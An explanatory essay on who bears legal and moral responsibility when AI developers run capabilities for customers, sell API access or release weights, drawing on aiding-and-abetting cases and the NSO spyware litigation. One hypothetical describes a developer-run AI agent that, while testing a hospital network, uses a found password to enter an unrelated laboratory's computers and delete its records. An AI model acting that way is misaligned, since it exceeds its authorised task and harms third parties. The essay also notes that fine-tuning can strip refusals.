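# Who bears responsibility when an AI developer operates a capability for its customers

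## How do running a capability, selling API access and releasing weights differ?

AI developers supply AI to customers in several ways, which differ in how much of the work the developer does itself. A developer can carry out a task for a customer and deliver the result. It can keep a model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it. It can also publish the model as files that anyone may download and run. If someone is harmed, for example because an attacker used the model to break into a network, the arrangement affects who could have noticed, who could have intervened and who may have to pay. Much of the relevant law developed around other trades, including spyware, arms exports and military contracting, and how well it fits AI is still unsettled.

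### Technical background

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law-review article, compares a model's code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the building.

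Inference is running the model on an input to get an output. Hosting means keeping the weights loaded on computers and performing inference on request. Fine-tuning is further training on extra data, which adapts a model to a particular job and can also remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another, so a customer's software can use a model that never leaves the host's machines.

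An AI agent is a system that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines agents by their ability to plan, adapt and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web.

Developers can restrict what customers do with their models through safeguards, a usage policy, or both. Safeguards are technical measures: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of use. A usage policy is a set of contractual rules on what customers may not do.

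### The three arrangements

Suppose a customer wants to know whether a hospital's computer network has security holes. In a developer-operated service, the customer names the network, and the developer's staff or systems probe it and send back a report. With API access, the customer directs the probing, using software that sends requests to a model on the servers of the developer or its cloud partner. With released weights, the customer downloads the model and runs it without the developer, who may never learn that the customer exists.

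Operational control is the practical power to run a system, see how it is used, choose how it does a task, change it and stop it. The table covers these five powers and a sixth, the choice of goal or target. Its entries describe typical cases.

| Power | Developer-operated service | API access | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the computation | The developer | The developer or its cloud partner | The user, or a host the user hires |
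| Who chooses the goal or target | The customer | The customer | The user |
| Who chooses the means | The developer | Mostly the customer, within the developer's safeguards | The user |
| Who can see the use | The developer | The customer, and the developer or host through its logs | The user and any host, but not the developer |
| Who can change the model | The developer | The developer; the customer only where the developer sells fine-tuning | Anyone with a copy |
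| Who can stop it | The developer | The developer or host, by blocking the account; the customer, by ceasing to send requests | The user or any host, but not the developer |

A developer loses the most control when it goes from selling API access to releasing weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the loss is permanent. Sites that distribute models can take the files down, which deters casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. A host can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights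 are public) can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

The customer picks the target in all three arrangements, so that row of the table hardly changes. If responsibility depended only on who picks the target, it would make little difference how the developer supplied its model. Any case for treating the arrangements differently therefore has to rest on the other five powers.

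The row on means is the least stable because of agents. Customers with API access used to specify each request, but now they may supply a goal and leave the model to work out the steps. If the developer built the agent and runs it on its own servers, the customer supplies only the goal, and the arrangement is a developer-operated service, whatever name it is sold under. If the customer built the agent, the customer decided which tools it could use and which actions needed a person's approval, and so keeps much of the control over means.

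The table records powers but not whether anyone uses them. For example, a developer may hold complete logs that none of its staff has read. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a host can authenticate, limit and block its users at any time, but that doing this well under heavy traffic is expensive and the technical measures sometimes fail.

### Where the labels mislead

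The usual scale from closed to open AI models is a poor guide to operational control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into seven levels, from "fully closed", where users cannot interact with the model directly, through hosted applications, API access and fine-tuning by API, to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. A customer who names a network and gets back a report may never interact with the model directly. That arrangement therefore belongs at the fully closed end, alongside models that companies keep for their own use, even though the developer does more for outsiders under it than under any other.

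Nobel and colleagues reject the single line and divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions that the operator adds to a user's input), operational control and records, the application layer through which people use the model, and the people who build it. Treating operational control and records as a separate component is useful for questions of responsibility. Under control, they include content filters, moderation tools and other layers that manage risk while the model runs. The records include published documentation and the logs, audit trails and performance figures that use generates.

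Their survey of ten leading models shows that the weights can be public when this component is not. Six of the ten had public weights, but none had public logs or ongoing performance figures. Anyone could download those six models, but doing so wouldn't show them how other people were using them. Once copies run on other people's machines, the developer knows little more about their use.

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether a person has the money, equipment and skill to use it. They calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at an initial cost of $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Smaller models need far less, and some run on a personal computer. But many users who are free to run the largest models themselves will pay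 someone else to do it. The staff work involved is another reason to do so. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), which draws on a workshop about Dutch institutions, reports that more control over a language model service also meant more work in funding, monitoring and user support.

An industry of third-party hosts now serves models whose weights have been released. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen across independent providers and found that a model's name was not enough to identify what a customer was getting. Providers differed in their safety wrappers, in how they compressed the weights and in how much text the model could take in. To the customer, this feels like API access. But the host is the one that can monitor use and cut customers off, while the company that trained the model has no more power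 over the hosted copy than over any other downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly assigns customer checks and usage monitoring to distribution platforms and the firms that deploy the models, which it regards as the main remaining points of control.

A single model can fall under two arrangements at once. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence and also charges customers to run the model for them on its own cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses this example to show that releasing weights and selling a managed service are separate decisions. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI in August 2025 offered its two gpt-oss models for download and through Microsoft's Azure cloud at the same time. Who controls gpt-oss therefore depends on the particular copy and the machine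 it runs on.

Selling API access does not always leave the developer with much operational control. A developer can install a closed model on a customer's isolated network, as happens with some classified military systems. The customer's programs still call the model through an API and the weights stay secret from the public, but the developer cannot see how the model is used unless the customer agrees to share its logs, and it cannot block accounts on that network.

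Suppliers can also place their own engineers with customers. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) describes a forward deployed engineer as a software engineer who alternates between working inside a customer's team and working on the supplier's own product. The data company Palantir shaped the role, and until 2016 it had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers. AI companies have now adopted the role on a large scale, and *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers* (Liang, 2026) described a race to hire for it. *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* (TechRadar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set up a dedicated Deployment Company and that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was putting $1 billion into an organisation that would embed thousands of engineers with customers. By October, Anthropic was part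 of the same push, according to *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic* (Hale, 2026).

A contract may provide only for API access while the developer's engineer works alongside the customer's staff, writes the instructions, connects the model to the customer's data and decides which tools an agent may use. Because that engineer is choosing the means, the arrangement may be closer to a developer-operated service than either side intended when they signed, depending on the details.

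Contract terms can also make a developer's control look greater than it is. Meta attaches a usage policy to its Llama weights and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that Llama models were used in military applications, which the licence prohibited, and concludes that such terms give little practical security once the weights are public. Meta can still sue a user it identifies, but it cannot monitor how the model is used or switch it off.

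### Legal terms

If the probing went ahead without the hospital's permission and crashed its computers, the hospital's claim would be mainly in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Many tort claims are for negligence, which means that the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the damage. Other torts require intent. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent. US courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to sellers of certain defective products.

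Direct liability is liability for one's own wrongful act or omission. The developer would face it if its own systems crashed the hospital's network. Secondary liability is liability for helping, inducing or conspiring in someone else's wrongful act. If the customer did the probing with a model supplied by the developer, the hospital might try to hold the developer secondarily liable, but would usually have to prove something about what the developer knew or intended. The hospital could also argue that the developer was itself negligent in how it supplied the model.

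Immunity and preemption can protect a defendant even if its conduct was wrongful. Immunity shields certain defendants, mainly governments, from suit or liability, and government contractors often argue that it should cover them too. Preemption is the rule that US federal law displaces conflicting state law. Most American tort law is state law, so a company that wins on preemption can defeat a claim that would otherwise have gone to trial.

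If the hospital wins, the court can award compensatory damages for its losses, here the repairs and the cancelled operations. It can add punitive damages to punish and deter, though courts generally reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct. The court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. If ordered to cut off a customer, a developer that hosts its model can do so within minutes. A developer that has released its weights can be ordered to stop publishing them, but it can't remove the copies already on other people's computers.

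### The claim that responsibility follows control

In his essay *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert argues that these differences in power should change who answers for the harm, because "responsibility should fall on those who controlled the relevant choices". Buytaert founded Drupal, a widely used open-source system for building websites. On his view, several people may share responsibility, because each controlled a different opportunity to prevent the harm. Model creators would answer for testing and for the decision to release, distributors for the origin and integrity of the files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

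The essay's argument rests largely on comparisons. A person who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, while the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. Responsibility for road safety is also divided. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer then causes. The bar is the most instructive example because its responsibility depends on what it could observe as well as what it could do. It had no control over the car, but it could see that the customer was drunk and could have refused to pour another drink.

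This principle is attractive, and it explains why the table of powers is useful, but a developer can give up control on purpose. Nobel and colleagues argue that current law may reward this. A developer that releases weights "as is" can say that it had no power over what came later and therefore did not cause the harm in the sense that negligence law requires, so the least reversible way to supply a model may carry the least legal risk. Buytaert's essay offers a possible reply, because it treats the release itself as a controlled choice for which the developer must answer. Developers do make real decisions at that point. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, for example, it fine-tuned the model into versions that would not refuse, to see what an attacker could get out of it. It is much less certain whether a court would trace harm back to a release years earlier, after strangers had altered the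 model.

Buytaert is also arguing for how things ought to be, from a position the essay describes as "firmly in the open-weights camp", and mostly has released models in mind. The essay barely discusses developers that do the work themselves. On its face, the principle should apply most strongly to such a developer, which runs the computation, picks the method, watches the results and can stop at any moment. But the customer chose the hospital as the target. "Control" covers both choosing the target and conducting the operation, and the principle does not settle how to divide responsibility when different parties do each.

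## When is a supplier the one who acts, and when only a helper?

Under an old and fairly firm rule of tort law, the party that conducts an operation is personally liable for any wrong it commits in doing so, even if it acts for someone else and on that person's orders. The usual citation is section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law on agents, who are people acting for someone else and under that person's control. Business Law Today gives the example of someone who causes a car accident while driving for a company. The driver is liable to the injured person, whether or not the company is too.

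An employer's orders mainly affect how the employer and the agent share the cost. A textbook from Saylor Academy explains that an agent who acted without authorisation must repay whatever the employer had to pay the victim. An agent who committed the tort on instructions owes the employer nothing, but the victim can still sue the agent. Agents also cannot plead that they had to obey, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) limits their duty of obedience to lawful instructions.

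If a developer's own system crashes a hospital's network during an unauthorised probe, the customer's request is no defence. The hospital must still prove a tort, for instance that the developer was careless. The customer doesn't escape liability either. In an old Illinois decision in the Caselaw Access Project, a man sent his agent to take someone else's team of draught animals. The decision treats people who command a tort the same as those who carry it out. A customer can also be liable for choosing a contractor badly. Open Casebook gives the example of hiring someone to deliver a pizza knowing that he always drives blindfolded.

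Many developers would be independent contractors, not agents in the strict sense, since their customers do not supervise the work. Contractors, like agents, are liable for their own torts. WhatsApp sued the spyware vendor NSO Group directly for its own conduct. If a company only supplied the tool, however, the hospital will usually have to rely on secondary liability.

### What makes a helper liable

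The main form of secondary liability for a supplier is aiding and abetting. It has three elements: someone else committed a wrong, the defendant knew of its own part in the wrongdoing, and the defendant gave substantial help. The leading civil case is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner, who had kept the books and handled the proceeds, liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. According to Lawfare, the court set out six factors for judging whether help is substantial, which lower courts later applied to terrorism suits because Congress had endorsed the case in a 2016 statute.

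The Supreme Court reworked that test in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms, did too little to remove it, and had algorithms that recommended ISIS content to users. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Court ruled unanimously for the companies. To be liable, they had to have taken a conscious and culpable part in a particular wrongful act, here the attack itself, rather than just helped an organisation in general.

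The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that a claimant with weak evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of help, and vice versa. The companies knew in general that ISIS used their services, but nothing tied their conduct to the nightclub attack. They ran the same platforms for everyone, and their algorithms handled ISIS posts like any others. The complaint therefore rested on their failure to stop ISIS, and the Court was reluctant to base liability on inaction without a strong showing of both help and knowledge.

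How far this protects other businesses is open to argument. Transnational Litigation Blog suggests that banks may be more exposed, because social media platforms run automatically once built, whereas a bank may know a lot about its customers. An AI developer that sells API access could resemble either. No employee looks at most of its traffic, but if its investigators have flagged an account, read the requests and understood which hospital the customer is attacking, it is closer to a bank.

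The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reports that on June 5, 2025, the Court again rejected a claim based on general knowledge, this time in a suit by the Mexican government against seven American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers very likely knew that some dealers sold guns illegally to buyers who supplied the cartels. But they sold through middlemen they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible. Developers that release model weights are in a similar position when an independent host serves the model to a criminal. They may be sure that some misuse will happen but unable to identify any instance of it.

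### Cox and the service provider that knew

*Taamneh* left open what happens when a supplier receives notices about particular customers. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question for copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended customers, but it cut off only 32 for infringement in that time and disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

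The Court held that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. The provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement; continuing to serve customers it knows will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A service counts as tailored only if it has no substantial lawful use. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa (2026) reads the decision as apparently rejecting an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough.

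All nine justices agreed on the result, but two objected to the rule. Justice Sotomayor's concurrence, which Justice Jackson joined, would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability and still found for Cox, because the notices identified a connection but not the person using it. Sotomayor objected that, under the majority's rule, a provider could without liability sell a connection to a customer who says another company has just cut him off for piracy.

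*Cox* offers some support to a developer selling access to a general-purpose model, but less than the result suggests. The decision interprets copyright law, so state courts deciding a hospital's tort claim need not follow it. The facts also differ, because Cox could not tell which person was using a connection or directly control what that person did, whereas a model's host can often read requests and refuse them individually. Copyright law has a separate doctrine, vicarious liability, for a defendant that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The appeals court had rejected that claim against Cox because it found no direct profit, and the Supreme Court declined to review the point.

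Proving that an AI model was tailored to unlawful use is harder than it sounds. Even a model trained specifically to break into networks has a substantial lawful use, because hospitals pay people to test their security. A developer would face more legal risk if it had advertised the model to criminals.

### Cisco and the surveillance system built for China

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) alleged much closer involvement. They practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China's Communist Party began suppressing in 1999, or are related to people who did. In 2011 they sued Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, and two of its executives over the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system used to find Falun Gong members. No court has tried the facts. Justice Sotomayor, in her dissent, takes them from the complaint, as judges must when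 a defendant asks them to dismiss a case before trial.

According to that account, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, so the Party invited bids from American companies. Cisco promised in its marketing in China to tailor the technology to the campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in the United States then designed a system that analysed patterns of Falun Gong internet activity to identify individual users. Engineers in San Jose continued to support and upgrade it, and Cisco later added video surveillance with facial recognition. Officials allegedly used information from the system, including details about relatives, while torturing Falun Gong members to make them renounce their beliefs.

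If true, these allegations show a known target, a product tailored to it and years of continuing service, all of which were missing in *Taamneh* and *Cox*. On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no right to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, without deciding whether the allegations amounted to aiding and abetting.

That statute, passed in 1789, lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over torts that violate international law. It does not create a cause of action, the right to sue over a particular wrong. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had left judges a narrow power to create such rights. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, withdrew that power. The majority reasoned that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress and that suits over foreign abuses can always disturb foreign relations. It did not revisit the assumption that courts can hear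 claims for three offences familiar in the eighteenth century: piracy, violations of safe conduct and infringements of ambassadors' rights. Because there was no claim for the underlying abuse, there could be no claim for helping with it.

This part of the ruling applies to operators and suppliers alike. A company that itself tortured foreigners would also escape a torture claim under the Alien Tort Statute. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) reports that detainees have already lost a $42 million verdict against the military contractor CACI because of the decision.

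The difference did matter to the Court's other holding. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture, and one plaintiff, a US citizen, had sued the two executives under it. The majority held that the Act does not reach those who aid torture. It relied on a 1994 securities case, *Central Bank of Denver*, in which the Court had refused to read liability for aiders into a statute that did not mention it. The majority added that to subject a person to torture is to cause them to undergo it, while a helper may be "one (or more) steps removed from the torturer". The Act still covers someone who orders the torture.

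Eight justices agreed with that outcome, but Justices Jackson and Kagan rejected the idea that Congress must use the words "aid" and "abet". Courts therefore need to read other federal statutes separately, though a claimant starts at a disadvantage where the text doesn't mention helpers. Where Congress has expressly named helpers, as in the terrorism statute behind *Taamneh*, a claimant can still sue them.

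The plaintiffs also have state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment. The trial court declined to hear these in 2014 after dismissing the international-law claims. After the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, both sides filed new briefs on September 2, 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the Alien Tort Statute still lets federal courts hear claims for torts that violate international law, and that state law now supplies the right to sue. Cisco replies that they raised this argument too late, that it goes beyond what the Supreme Court sent back, and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear state-law claims on this basis.

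Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) sides firmly with the plaintiffs; its author had joined a brief supporting them. It adds that if Cisco is right, the claims would have to go to a state court. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*, likewise expects future claimants to turn to state and foreign law. The ruling therefore removes one kind of lawsuit against technology suppliers, though it is the kind that foreign victims of government abuse had tried most often, and it does not establish that supplying such a system is lawful.

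### Doing harm and enabling it

Moral philosophers draw a similar line between doing harm and enabling it. A person does harm by causing it through their own action, and enables harm, in the sense that matters for suppliers, by providing something that another person then freely uses to cause it. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish, in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), traced the law's separate treatment of helpers to ordinary beliefs about free choice. People do not usually think that one person's deliberate act was caused by whoever made it possible, so a helper's responsibility has to derive from the wrongdoer's. John Gardner objected in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that helpers do make a causal difference to the harm, through what the wrongdoer does.

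Suppose a developer knows that a customer plans to shut down a hospital and can't do it without the model, but sells access anyway. The fact that the customer sends the commands doesn't seem to make the developer any less to blame, since the developer understood the plan and could have prevented the harm by declining the sale. The Golden Shield case is similar, because the plaintiffs allege that China could not have built the system alone. Sotomayor makes the legal version of this argument in her dissent. She argues that a company that fitted out a torture chamber with all the necessary tools would also have subjected the victims to torture.

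The best reply concedes that a knowing supplier can be as blameworthy as the user, and sometimes more so, for example if the user is a frightened subordinate. The distinction between acting and helping is still useful because it affects what else has to be true before blame is appropriate. Anyone who crashes a hospital's network needs a justification, but selling access to a model doesn't require one, because the same sale serves the hospital's own security team. The sale becomes wrong only in light of what the seller knew or intended. Being indispensable to the customer adds little by itself, since the customer's electricity company is indispensable too.

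The common law mostly fits this reply. Sotomayor's concurrence in *Cox* gives the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. A court may find that the supplier intended to help with the shooting, even if the supplier did not want it to happen. The difference between doing and enabling is therefore large for a general-purpose product sold to strangers, and it shrinks as the supplier learns more about a particular plan. The *Cisco* majority justifies its reading of the torture statute by reference to who should make the law, but that reading is harder to defend on moral grounds because it excludes even the best-informed and most willing helper.

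A developer that runs the operation itself can also be liable for harm that involves little or no moral fault. If the customer forges the hospital's consent, a developer that runs the probe in good faith may still be liable for trespass, because an honest mistake about permission is generally no defence. A supplier deceived by the same forgery would lack the knowledge required for aiding and abetting.

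### Whose act is an AI agent's step?

All of this assumes that we can tell who acted, which is harder with AI agents. Suppose the customer asks a developer-run agent to test the hospital's network, this time with the hospital's permission. The agent finds a password for an outside laboratory's computers, logs in and deletes the laboratory's records. The customer never mentioned the laboratory, and nobody at the developer chose it.

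The software cannot legally be the wrongdoer. An AI agent is not an agent under the American Law Institute's definition, which describes a relationship between two persons. The official commentary on the Restatement calls computer programs instrumentalities of the persons who use them. So if the login is anyone's act, it must be the customer's or the developer's, and in ordinary speech both were using the program.

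The law on hired work is the closest guide. An employer is liable for an employee's torts because it controls, or has the right to control, what the American Law Institute calls the "manner and means" of the work. A customer who hires an independent firm and specifies only the result is generally not liable for torts the firm commits in doing the work, although there are exceptions, including for unusually dangerous work. By analogy, the customer is responsible for the goal it sets, and the developer that built and runs the agent is responsible for the steps the agent takes. If the customer had asked for the laboratory's records to be destroyed, both would be liable, the customer for ordering the destruction and the developer for carrying it out. When the goal was lawful and only the step was wrongful, the developer is the more natural defendant.

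The analogy leads to a different result when the customer has built the agent using API access. The customer keeps much of the control over how the agent works, so its steps look like the customer's own, even though the developer's servers computed them. Similarly, the Court treated Cox as a supplier even though Cox's equipment carried the infringing files.

This argument is weak for a developer that runs its own agent, even if its model responds to all customers in the same way, much as Twitter's algorithms treated all posts alike. Those algorithms sorted material that other people had written, and Cox could not direct what its customers did. But an agent that finds a password and logs in with it has carried out the harmful step, for a customer who may not know about it.

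Even if a court attributes the login to the developer, it cannot simply attribute an intention too. Some torts require intent, and no person intended to enter the laboratory's network. The law sometimes treats people as intending a result they know is substantially certain to follow from their actions, but a developer who knows that one run in ten thousand will go astray does not thereby know that this run will. The laboratory would probably do better to claim negligence, arguing that the developer gave the agent too much freedom or failed to watch it. It would then need to prove that a careful operator would have prevented the login, but not that the developer knowingly helped anyone.

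## What did the NSO case decide about a vendor that runs its own tool?

The closest decided case to a developer breaking into computers at a customer's request concerns spyware. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone without the owner noticing, and sells it to governments. In 2019 Pegasus reached about 1,400 phones and other devices through WhatsApp, which Meta (then Facebook) owns. WhatsApp and Facebook sued NSO in a federal court in California on October 29 of that year. They have won on liability, damages and an injunction, and NSO is appealing. The judge's decision was narrower than a ruling that a vendor which runs its own tool is the hacker.

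### What happened when a customer entered a phone number

WhatsApp connects two users through a signalling server and then passes their data through a relay server. According to the *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Pegasus relied on a modified version of the WhatsApp app, known in the case as the WhatsApp Installation Server. To build it, NSO had to reverse-engineer WhatsApp's software, or take it apart to learn how it works.

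An attack began when a government customer chose a person and entered that person's phone number. The installation server sent messages to the phone through WhatsApp's servers, as an ordinary user's app would, and used the replies to learn about the phone's operating system and memory. It then installed Pegasus without the owner having to click on anything. Pegasus could then collect messages and locations and turn on the microphone and camera.

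In its motion for summary judgment, WhatsApp called the customer's role in this process "minimal". Citing depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) and NSO's documents, it argued that the customer only had to enter the number and press a button, and that NSO's system did the rest. NSO has maintained that only its clients operate Pegasus and that its staff have no access to the intelligence those clients gather.

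These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because either party's role could be called operating the tool. The customer chose the target and gave the command. NSO decided how the system would carry it out, and changed the method whenever WhatsApp's defences interfered. The word "minimal" also came from WhatsApp's lawyers, and no court has adopted it as a finding.

Whether NSO could see what its customers were doing is a separate dispute. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the digital-rights group and ten other organisations filed in support of WhatsApp, quotes three statements on this. NSO has claimed that it could not get enough data to tell whether a customer had misused Pegasus. In 2019 its co-founder Shalev Hulio said the company could not act without being able to check. An employee told the New Yorker that NSO receives an immediate report of every phone hacked.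 All three statements were made outside court, and the organisations quoting them want NSO to lose, but NSO can hardly have been both unable to see its customers' activity and able to check it.

### The claim to a foreign state's immunity

Foreign governments are generally immune from suit in American courts, and NSO first tried to end the case by arguing that it shared this immunity because it acted as an agent for its government customers. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the district court rejected the argument in July 2020. The judge was also unconvinced that NSO had merely followed its customers' directions and had no part in the targeting.

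The Ninth Circuit agreed on November 8, 2021. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 determines which entities can claim a foreign state's immunity, and that the Act excludes private companies that no state owns. How NSO's government customers used its technology made no difference. Stempel (2021), in *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware*, reported that Microsoft, Google and Cisco had supported WhatsApp. Their brief described surveillance technology such as Pegasus as "powerful, and dangerous". Cisco was still defending itself at that time against the claims over China's Golden Shield.

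The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023, after the immunity question had delayed the case for more than two years. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* summarises the outcome as a refusal to give vendors immunity merely because their clients are states.

### What made NSO liable

On December 20, 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled on liability without a trial because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. Three claims remained: violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), violation of its California equivalent, and breach of contract.

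The federal Act applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. Hamilton had earlier limited WhatsApp to arguing that NSO exceeded its access, because every WhatsApp user may send messages and NSO was therefore authorised to send them too, even if they contained spyware. NSO argued that its messages passed through WhatsApp's servers like any others, and that whatever Pegasus collected came from the phones. It read the Act as covering only people who take information from the same computer they were allowed to use. WhatsApp read the Act as covering information from any protected computer, and neither side could cite a case that settled the point.

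Hamilton avoided it by relying on what happened before Pegasus was on a phone. The installation server first had to obtain details of how the phone's operating system was structured and where crucial memory files were. She found it enough that those details travelled back through WhatsApp's servers and that an ordinary user of the app could not have obtained them. She relied on NSO's decision to redesign Pegasus to escape detection, after WhatsApp had fixed the original breach, as proof of intent.

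The liability finding therefore rests on what NSO's system did to WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus, not on the surveillance that followed. If a similar tool obtained nothing through the platform's servers, a court would have to answer the question Hamilton left open.

The California claim also required access to a computer in California. The evidence showed that Pegasus code passed through WhatsApp's servers there 43 times in May 2019. NSO argued that WhatsApp's system, not NSO, had picked those servers. WhatsApp could not test this because NSO had offered the source code from only one server, and only Israeli citizens could view it, in Israel. Hamilton found that NSO had repeatedly disobeyed her orders to hand over evidence. As a sanction, she treated the use of California servers as NSO's deliberate choice.

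The contract claim rested on WhatsApp's terms of service, which forbid users to reverse-engineer the app. NSO did not deny that it must have done so. It suggested that it might have done so before agreeing to the terms, but it offered no evidence of when, and Hamilton saw no plausible way NSO could have obtained the software without agreeing to them. WhatsApp also accused NSO of breaking other terms, including a ban on sending harmful code, but Hamilton discussed only reverse engineering in her reasons for finding a breach.

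### Did it matter who operated Pegasus?

The NSO case did not decide how the law treats a vendor that runs its own tool. NSO argued that its government clients, not NSO, had obtained any information from the phones. Hamilton's 2024 order rejects this argument in a parenthesis and one later sentence. The Act also covers anyone who conspires to commit the offence, so letting customers operate Pegasus was no defence.

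Hamilton never decided whether NSO or its customers operated Pegasus. In one passage she describes NSO's clients sending the files that led to infection, and in another she writes that the installation server sent the messages. WhatsApp asked for sanctions concerning both the California servers and the customers' use of Pegasus. The second might have answered the question, but she granted only the first. NSO's liability could therefore be direct, as the intruder, or secondary, as a party to its customers' intrusion.

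The judge said very little about conspiracy. A conspiracy requires an agreement, and she did not spell out what NSO and its customers had agreed to do. Perhaps she thought it was obvious, since the customers were paying for a tool that breaks into phones and NSO kept it working for them. The Ninth Circuit may want more than that if it thinks it matters who operated the tool.

The contract claim hardly depends on whether NSO or its customers operated the tool. NSO had to reverse-engineer WhatsApp to build the installation server, so it had broken WhatsApp's terms before any customer used the server to attack a phone.

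### From $167 million to $4.4 million

In 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp all of the $444,719 it had requested in compensation, plus $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to *Trial victory for Meta and WhatsApp in spyware case* by Davis Polk, WhatsApp's lead trial counsel. The punitive award was about 376 times the compensation.

Hamilton applied the US Constitution's limits on punitive damages in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). Under Ninth Circuit precedent, punitive damages can exceed nine times the compensation only if the economic loss was small and the conduct was "particularly egregious". If the loss was significant, the limit is four times the compensation for conduct that was not particularly egregious and nine times for worse conduct.

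Hamilton limited NSO's punitive damages to nine times the compensation. She thought the compensation, $444,719, was a small sum for a company of Meta's size, but she was unwilling to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious" because courts had so far seen too few cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era. She added that later courts might see it differently. She chose the maximum within the limit because NSO's intrusions were repeated, deliberate and covert. That came to $4,002,471, and adding the compensation made the final judgment $4,447,190, about 97 percent less than the jury had awarded.

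The compensation was low, roughly $318 per device, because it covered only WhatsApp's losses. Hamilton had kept evidence about the targets' identities and occupations from the jury, so the jurors set damages without learning whether the targets were journalists, activists or criminals. Since punitive damages are a multiple of compensation, the absence from the case of the people whose phones NSO's customers had searched lowered both figures.

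### The injunction and the customers it leaves out

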